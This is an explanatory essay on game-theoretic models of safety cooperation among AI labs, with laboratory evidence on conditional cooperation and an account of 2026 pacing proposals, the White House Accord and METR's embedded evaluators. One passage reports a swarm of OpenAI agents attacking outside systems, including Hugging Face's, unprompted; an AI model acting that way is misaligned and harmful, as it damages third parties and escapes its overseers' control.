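# Cooperation on Safety Between AI Labs When Decision Makers Are Boundedly Rational

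## The game AI developers face and what bounded rationality changes

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The labs compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and any of them can get ahead by testing less, releasing sooner or moving staff from safety research to products. Labs cooperate on safety when each forgoes these ways of saving time or money on the understanding that the others will too. According to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". In the longer paper behind that post, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a lab as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level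 of investment in responsible development, even if it continues to race its rivals in research.

A lab's safety effort is whatever it gives up, in months of delay, staff time or computing power, for safety that benefits all labs. Testing that only keeps a lab's own customers happy doesn't count, since the lab would do it anyway. Other labs benefit from safety effort because the damage from one lab's accident spreads to the rest. Similarly, a failure at one nuclear plant can make the public lose trust in every plant. OpenAI gives the example of the American nuclear power industry, which set up and funded its own private inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident.

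Labs that share a danger also have an incentive to do too little about it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each bear only part of the danger their own speed adds. In the worked example, they take 18 months to go from models that automate machine learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field. The common rule that would be best for the three labs as a group would extend this to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption and the 69 months is calculated from the model, so the figures illustrate the gap but are not forecasts.

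Some AI lab leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Labs have since proposed or signed several kinds of arrangement, including pledges, outside evaluators and limits on pace. Most arguments about whether these arrangements can hold come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Most of these arguments assume that decision makers calculate correctly and judge their rivals correctly.

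### The four-lab game

Take four labs with 20 units of resources each. Each lab decides how many units to spend on safety effort and keeps the rest. Every unit spent on safety returns 0.4 units to each of the four labs, including the one that spent it. If *g* stands for a lab's own contribution and *G* for the total of all four, the lab's payoff is

20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

Economists call this a public goods game, because nobody can keep a lab that gave nothing from enjoying the returns. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used exactly these numbers in a laboratory experiment. The payoffs for a lab that gives everything or nothing look like this:

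| Rivals contributing all 20 units | Lab contributes 20 | Lab contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 20 |
| one | 16 | 28 |
| two | 24 | 36 |
| three | 32 | 44 |

Each lab ends up with 32 if all four contribute and keeps its 20 if none does. A free rider, a lab that benefits from the others' contributions without making its own, gets 44 if the other three contribute. A lab that contributes alone is left with 8.

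The difference is 12 in every row because a lab that contributes 20 units gets only 0.4 × 20 = 8 of them back, whatever its rivals do. For a lab that cares only about its own payoff, contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice no matter what the others do. All four labs contributing nothing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each lab then ends up with 20 units, when it would have had 32 if all four had contributed everything.

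The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the order of four payoffs. The payoff is highest for defecting on a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. If we treat a lab's three rivals as a single opponent, the four-lab game has the same order, with payoffs of 44, 32, 20 and 8.

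The game leaves out a lot, including differences in size between labs, the stake that people outside the labs have, and the possibility that some kinds of safety effort achieve nothing until they pass a threshold. The figure of 0.4 isn't based on any measurement of what labs get back, but any return between 0.25 and 1 creates the same conflict, because each unit a lab gives then returns more than one unit to the group as a whole but less than one unit to that lab.

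### Repeated play

Labs interact repeatedly. They release a model, see some of what their rivals did, and release another. A lab that stops cooperating on safety can lose its rivals' cooperation in later rounds, and this may be enough to deter it.

Suppose that all four labs follow grim trigger, the strategy of contributing everything until anyone defects and then contributing nothing forever. The continuation weight, δ, is how much the next round counts relative to the present one. It multiplies a lab's patience by the chance that the game continues. A lab that values next round's payoff at 90% of this round's, and thinks there is an 80% chance of a next round, has a δ of 0.72.

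A lab that keeps contributing earns 32 in every round, which adds up to 32/(1 − δ). A lab that defects earns 44 once and 20 in every round after that, or 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good when

32 ≥ 44(1 − δ) + 20δ

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting brings in 12 extra units now and costs 12 in every later round, so the later rounds together have to weigh at least as much as the present one. The threat is credible, because once the others have stopped contributing a lab can do no better than stop as well.

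Purely selfish labs can therefore cooperate when δ ≥ 0.5, but they won't necessarily do so. Never contributing is also an equilibrium for the four labs at any δ, and the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium they reach. Askell and colleagues compare the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter would join the hunt if the others did and would otherwise prefer to hunt a hare alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a much more detailed model of AI development with the same problem. In it, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

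Laboratory experiments support part of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. Among experienced players, however, cooperation takes hold only under conditions stricter than the formula's threshold.

The formula also assumes that the game has no known last round. If everyone knows which round is last, a payoff maximiser contributes nothing in it. There is then no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so it contributes nothing in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This makes the formula harder to apply to AI development, which some people expect to have a finish line.

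### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known formal treatment, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from not at all (0) to as much as a disaster (1). When capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 75% with four. Halving enmity lowers the four-team figure to 50%. If enmity stays at its maximum but the four teams know everyone's capability, the figure rises from 75% to 80%, because close rivals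 then know that they are close. The model shaped much of the later discussion, but it leaves out reciprocity, trust and error because every team decides once and plays the Nash equilibrium exactly.

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds rounds and a conditionally safe strategy, which starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. Players imitate whatever has been working, with some errors, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The conditional strategy holds up well when the prize is many rounds away, even if unsafe work is hard to detect, but it fails when the prize is near because a team that has cut corners from the beginning is already too far ahead. If the prize is near and cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, safe conduct is better for the whole group once the risk of disaster from unsafe work exceeds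 about 33%, but safe strategies win out only above about 78%. A near prize corresponds to a low δ in the four-lab game.

Askell and colleagues asked a more practical question: what would have to change for cooperation to become rational? They start from two labs and four payoffs. A lab gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects on a cooperator and *d* if both defect. If it thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is rational when

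*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Their five conditions for cooperation follow directly from this inequality: high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a less painful *b*), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a worse *d*).

The four-lab example shows how the effect of trust depends on the payoffs. With the three rivals again acting as one, the left side is 12 less than the right at every value of *p*, so in a single round more trust alone cannot make cooperation rational, even if the lab is certain that the others will cooperate. If regulators or customers penalise a lab for cheating on cooperative rivals, so that its payoff drops from 44 to 30, cooperation becomes rational once *p* passes 86%. If the lone contributor's payoff also rises from 8 to 16, that threshold falls to 67%.

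Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies how labs behave. They assume that labs defect on purpose, though a lab might instead fail to foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. They also assume that each lab understands perfectly what the other is doing, and that companies care only about profit. They say they find this last assumption implausible but adopt it as a worst case.

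### Three departures from the textbook player

Those omissions correspond to three ways real decision makers differ from the textbook player: they hold wrong beliefs, they choose with some noise, and they have motives other than payoff. Wrong beliefs and noise count as bounded rationality insofar as they are systematic and come from limited information, attention or reasoning. A motive such as fairness is not strictly bounded rationality, because someone can reason flawlessly in pursuit of a fair outcome, but it undermines the standard predictions just as much.

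We say that a mechanism *survives* a departure if it still sustains cooperation when that departure is present. A mechanism can survive one of the three departures but not another. Grim trigger is a convenient first case.

Wrong beliefs can stop it from ever getting started. Suppose that a lab's three rivals are either all following grim trigger, with probability *p*, or will never contribute. Compared with never contributing, following grim trigger gains the lab 12(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) in the good case and costs it 12 in the bad one. Starting to contribute is worthwhile only if

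*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.5, a lab contributes only if it is certain that its rivals are willing to cooperate. At δ = 0.6 it needs a probability of at least two thirds, and at δ = 0.8 at least a quarter. If four labs with δ = 0.6 are all willing to cooperate but each puts the chance that the others are willing at one half, none of them contributes, even though the payoffs would support cooperation. Higher-order beliefs, or beliefs about others' beliefs, can also prevent cooperation, because a lab may hold back only out of fear that its rivals expect it to.

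Noise undermines grim trigger even more. A lab can miss a commitment because a team misread a policy or a test broke, and its rivals can mistake an honest delay for a breach. If each of the four labs slips by accident in one round out of twenty, the chance that they get through ten rounds without a slip is about 13%, and a single slip ends cooperation for good under grim trigger. Askell and colleagues mention in passing that some forgiveness is valuable for this reason, and researchers can use formal models of error and limited reasoning to work out how much.

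Other motives can make a lab more or less willing to contribute. A unit of safety effort leaves the lab that contributes it 0.6 worse off on balance and its three rivals 1.2 better off in total. An executive who values a rival's gain at least half as much as the lab's own will therefore contribute without any threat. An executive who mainly wants to stay ahead has a reason not to, because the same unit improves each rival's position relative to the lab by a full unit. People who care about fairness may contribute gladly when others do, but refuse to support those who don't, even when refusing leaves them worse off.

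### Why the effect can go either way

Evidence from single-round games suggests that confused or emotional players make cooperation easier. Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students in Zurich play the game once, anonymously, after all of them had passed a quiz on the payoffs. The standard prediction is that players contribute nothing, but the students gave an average of 6.7 of their 20 tokens, or 33.5%, which is enough to capture a third of the available gain. Gächter and colleagues report a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma. Across eight versions of the game, played once or without feedback in between, between 28% and 64% of participants cooperated. They cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection, although this difference should not matter to a player with a dominant strategy.

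Part of this arises because the predictions are at the extremes of what people can give. People can only err upwards when theory predicts that everyone gives zero, and only downwards when it predicts that everyone gives everything, as under grim trigger with a high δ. The same careless or kind-hearted person therefore seems to help cooperation in a single round but to threaten a long-running agreement.

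Doubts about a rival's rationality can either prevent cooperation or sustain it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms suspect that the other is a type that never stops racing. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, although both would rather stop together. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the opposite result for a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where suspecting that the other player may not be fully rational can rescue cooperation if the game is long enough or the suspicion strong enough. The results differ because restraint is pointless against a rival that will never stop, but cooperating is worthwhile with one that might return the favour.

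Fischbacher and colleagues note in a footnote that a selfish player may find it worthwhile to contribute if someone who moves later gives more when others have given more. Under the four-lab payoffs, a lab that visibly gives one unit is down 0.6. If one rival responds with a unit of its own, the lab recovers 0.4 and is still down 0.2. If two rivals respond, it is up 0.2, so contributing benefits even a selfish lab.

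## What AI developers have proposed and signed

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei were still discussing what they would do if every competitor paused. By early December, Anthropic had postponed training its next model, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. These steps were all voluntary, and no law stops the companies from reversing them.

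### From the employees' statement to the White House Accord

Lab employees acted first. In July, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It calls on the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A later version has 1,386 names.

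The statement is a request, so it contains no promise that anyone could check or break. The signatories explained that no lab had slowed down alone because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public signatures can reduce the mutual doubt that keeps willing labs from starting to contribute under grim trigger. They help only partly, because most signatories don't decide how fast their companies move. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed but warned that such an effort works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can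 make things worse".

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The next day, 12 September, Amodei published a plan.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

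The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei calls some forms of this "legally challenging" without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

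Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps were proposals that Anthropic could not carry out alone. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Amodei expects some international agreements to be much harder than others. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, shared testing before release harder, and a limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

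Rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. These posts set no date or limit, so it's hard to see what would count as going back on them. Altman was more specific in promising that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. He said the company could start on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

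On 29 September, company leaders met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the one-page accord, they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding".

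The Accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment if someone notices. Outside auditors might, but the text is only one page long, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what counts as a breach. The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text mentions possible future laws without saying what they would require.

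### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic carried out its own part of the September plan on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started to get much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders can read that material and publish their conclusions.

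Anthropic gave METR's six people equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasized Anthropic's right to demand redactions. Both terms applied to METR's early November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

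Rival labs can therefore read METR's verdict but can't check most of the evidence behind it, so a rival deciding whether to hold back has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. The redactions are hard to object to on safety grounds, though, because publishing a lab's best ways of speeding up research would help every other lab go faster.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR hasn't earned this trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of them. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This last objection seems the most serious if Anthropic ever breaks a promise, because METR could report the breach but couldn't stop a training run. Amodei compares embedded evaluators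 to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

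*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes several proposed rules for frontier AI companies. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government testers or licensed third parties could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A company whose models passed certain capability thresholds could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

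The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has unilaterally committed that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and holding back general release of new frontier models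 until its filters against misuse improve.

The public can see whether Anthropic has released a model, but only someone inside the company could tell whether its researchers used a new model for forbidden work on the tenth day. A delay is also hard to verify without knowing the original schedule. METR's team may be able to check both the internal use and the delay. But Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end one early without breaking its word.

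In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that its makers can no longer stop, and nothing else advances during the waits, the policy delays that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do so too.

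OpenAI has put more emphasis on shared measurements. On 21 September it called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it proposed combining collective action by labs with government measures that change labs' incentives and make monitoring easier, but left the details of pacing for later.

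In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more definite proposal. He published a history of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. As Kaplan recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Pachocki suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

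OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluating its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news analysis, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. Labs do not yet have a common limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three pacing proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree.

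Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded "in kind" to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Each lab gave up some secrecy, a small case of the reciprocity that could make a visible contribution worthwhile in the four-lab game. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Labs measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it misses any gains from that stage. Each company also measured its own models, so rivals again have to take its word for the results.

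### Commercial motives and Chinese competition

Sacks responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. Leading labs might welcome rules that they can afford to follow but challengers can't. They might also want to act before Congress does, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Anthropic's caution has not obviously hurt it either. The company went public in November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay.

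Both companies have since slowed some of their work without a law requiring it, which is roughly what Sacks asked for. The delays are short, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small challengers would be exempt until they caught up. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. These positions suggest that he wants more than gentle regulation.

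A proposal can serve Anthropic's interests and still be sincere. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends on safety being good for business. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race towards superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety.

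The other main objection is that Chinese developers would keep going. Amodei largely concedes this. He writes that US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that lead. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

Häggström's assumption of six generations allows a rough estimate of this constraint. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which fits within the lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 360 and 540 days, which would nearly use up a twelve-month lead or exceed it. The calculation is crude, because work can continue during a wait and Chinese developers might slow down too. Still, it suggests that the longer waiting period would require either a bigger lead or China's participation. Amodei is pursuing both, through tighter export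 controls and international talks. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Häggström rejects the calculation, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

In the four-lab game, an unpaced Chinese developer would be a fifth lab that contributes nothing and gets the same return from safety effort as the others. If the original four contribute everything, they still earn 32 each, as before, while the newcomer earns 52. Amodei and Sacks fear falling behind, which the payoff formula leaves out.

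### Six mechanisms

The events of 2026 suggest six ways of getting labs to cooperate on safety:

1. A unilateral example is safety effort that one lab makes openly, without requiring anything of its rivals, in the hope that they will follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one.
2. A voluntary pledge is a public promise of safety effort that carries no legal penalty if the lab breaks it. The companies that signed the White House Accord made such a pledge together.
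3. A conditional commitment is a published promise whose force depends on what rival labs do. A lab might promise to wait 90 days for as long as every other frontier lab does, and some companies' safety frameworks already contain clauses about rivals.
4. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, who check whether it keeps its commitments. METR's team at Anthropic is an example.
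5. Sanctions by rivals are penalties that other labs impose on a lab that cuts corners, even at some cost to themselves. The closest thing in Amodei's essays is the pressure that Anthropic puts on competitors through its recruits.
6. A common speed limit is a ceiling on the pace of development that applies to every frontier lab, by agreement or by law. It can be a waiting period, as Amodei proposes, or a capability threshold, as Pachocki does.

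These mechanisms act on different parts of the four-lab game. Examples and pledges change what each lab expects of the others, but not the payoffs. A conditional commitment ties one lab's contribution to its rivals' contributions, and evaluators help those rivals see what the lab has contributed. Sanctions reduce the 44 units that a lone free rider can earn. An enforced speed limit removes the option of contributing nothing.

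## Conditional cooperation and the decline of contributions

When Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build a better one, the payoffs of its rivals don't change. A unilateral example can therefore work only if rivals respond to it. In laboratory experiments, most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do or when they expect others to.

Conditional cooperation differs from altruism and "warm glow" (the pleasure of giving), which Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation* don't depend on what other people do. An altruistic lab would give as much alongside three free riders as alongside three generous rivals. Conditional cooperation also differs from the strategic reciprocity behind grim trigger, in which a selfish lab cooperates to keep its rivals cooperating in later rounds. An experiment has to remove later rounds to tell these two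 apart, because the selfish lab then stops cooperating while the conditional cooperator still matches what others give.

### How the strategy method works

Someone who gives nothing in an ordinary game may be selfish or may expect the others to give nothing, and watching them play doesn't show which. Fischbacher and colleagues addressed this with the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every situation. Each of their 44 students first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for every average the other three group members might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens.

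A roll of a four-sided die picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed the amounts they had chosen outright. If those three had chosen 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth had written 5 in the row for 6, the fourth gave 5 tokens and the group's total was 23. Any row could therefore cost a student real money, and because the students played only once, nobody could profit later from having matched the others' contributions.

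A selfish player who understands the game writes zero in every row. Thirteen students (30%) did so. Another 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the others' average. Six (14%) had "hump-shaped" tables. On average, these six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then cut back as the others gave more. The last three students fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest tended to give less than the others, and fewer than 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave.

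These proportions have held up fairly well. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation is the most common pattern and free riding is frequent, while people who give generously whatever others do are very rare. *Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of the other types. The hump-shaped type makes up about 10% of participants across samples, according to *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026), and has also been found among people who manage shared forests in rural Ethiopia.

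### Why contributions fall

Contributions in repeated public goods games usually start at a moderate level and then fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) investigated why in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in the same table and play ten rounds of the ordinary game, with new groups every round. Based on their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders, 12% had a hump-shaped contribution pattern, and 10% could not be classified. In each round the students also guessed what the others would give, and earned a little extra for accuracy. Contributions began at about 8 of 20 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round. In almost every round, the students gave less on average than they expected the others to give.

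The four-lab game shows how this can happen. Suppose one lab free rides. The other three start by giving all 20 units, then each gives the average of what its rivals gave in the previous round. Each of these three labs has two matchers and one free rider as rivals, so its contribution shrinks by a third every round.

| Round | Each matcher gives | Each matcher earns | Free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
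| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 36 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 20.8 | 24.7 |

The matchers earn more than 20 in every round, so the free rider never leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. All three would continue to earn 24 each if they kept giving 20 despite the free rider, but their earnings fall because they refuse to give more than the average.

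If everyone matches only in part, contributions fall even without a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter summarise their students' tables with an average rule:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average

If four labs applied this rule to the previous round, starting from 20, their contributions would fall to 9.5, then 5.0, 3.1 and 2.3, and level off at about 1.7. This fall is steeper than the one the free rider caused among full matchers.

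The students' contributions fell more slowly because their expectations took time to adjust. A student's new expectation was roughly 0.42 times what the others had just given plus 0.57 times the old expectation. A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 5 would expect about 7.9 next time.

Partial matching and falling expectations could each drive the decline, so Fischbacher and Gächter separated them by simulation. When simulated players revised their expectations as the students did but fully matched what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8. When the players followed the students' actual tables instead, the simulation tracked the real decline closely. The students gave a bit less than they expected of others, which lowered contributions and made them more pessimistic. Replacing the different types with identical average players made little difference until the last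 few rounds, so free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

Wolff (2017) found that the preferences people reveal should give groups equilibria with positive contributions far more often than a leading model of fairness predicts. It is therefore still somewhat puzzling that groups that play repeatedly fail to settle on these equilibria.

The share of free riders may be the most worrying number for the labs. If four lab leaders were like four randomly chosen Zurich students, the chance that none of them would be a free rider would be only about 35%. But lab leaders aren't a random sample of those students, and nobody has had them fill in the table.

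### Cooperation or confusion?

Another explanation is that many participants don't understand the game. Someone who mistakes it for a stag hunt will think they can earn the most by matching what others give. Over the rounds, they notice that giving costs them money, so they give less. This would produce both the matching and the decline even if participants didn't care about fairness.

James Andreoni (1995) argued that about half of the cooperation in these games came from confusion, but he attributed the decline in contributions to frustrated kindness. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) reached the same estimate by having people play with computers, which can't benefit from generosity. But they found that falling confusion could explain all of the decline.

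In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) also tested the strategy method with computer players. The familiar types appeared even then, and people who misunderstood the game cooperated more. In a much larger follow-up, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2022) had 845 people fill in the strategy-method table once for human partners and once for computers that gave random amounts. The share classed as conditional cooperators was 76% with humans and 69% with computers. Only 7% matched the humans and gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

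That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tables measure a taste for fairness. It could still reflect habit more than confusion. Matching what others do is useful in everyday dealings with people one will meet again, and Otsubo and colleagues suggest that people may carry the habit into the laboratory. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept that an ingrained habit might affect how people play with computers, but reply that it could just as easily affect how they play one-off games with strangers, so those games wouldn't measure people's real preferences either.

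Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to separate the possible motives for matching others' contributions by removing them one at a time. All the players were human. First the table referred to contributions chosen by outsiders, so players had no kindness from their group to return. Then a computer generated the contributions, so there was no human example to conform to. Finally the table showed random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution, and people still gave more when the number was higher. This remaining effect accounted for about two thirds of the matching, and the two economists attribute it mainly to confusion and to anchoring on whatever number is in view. In a second version, in which separate groups of people saw the first and last tables, it accounted for 59%, or 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions.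 Dislike of unequal payoffs explained most of the remainder, and returning kindness explained almost nothing.

The most direct evidence against the confusion hypothesis comes from *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023), a small experiment with 93 students. The researchers told some of the students that contributing zero would earn them the most, and explained why. Of those students, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who got the usual instructions. Over ten rounds, the informed students gave 7.5 tokens on average and the others gave 9.1, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

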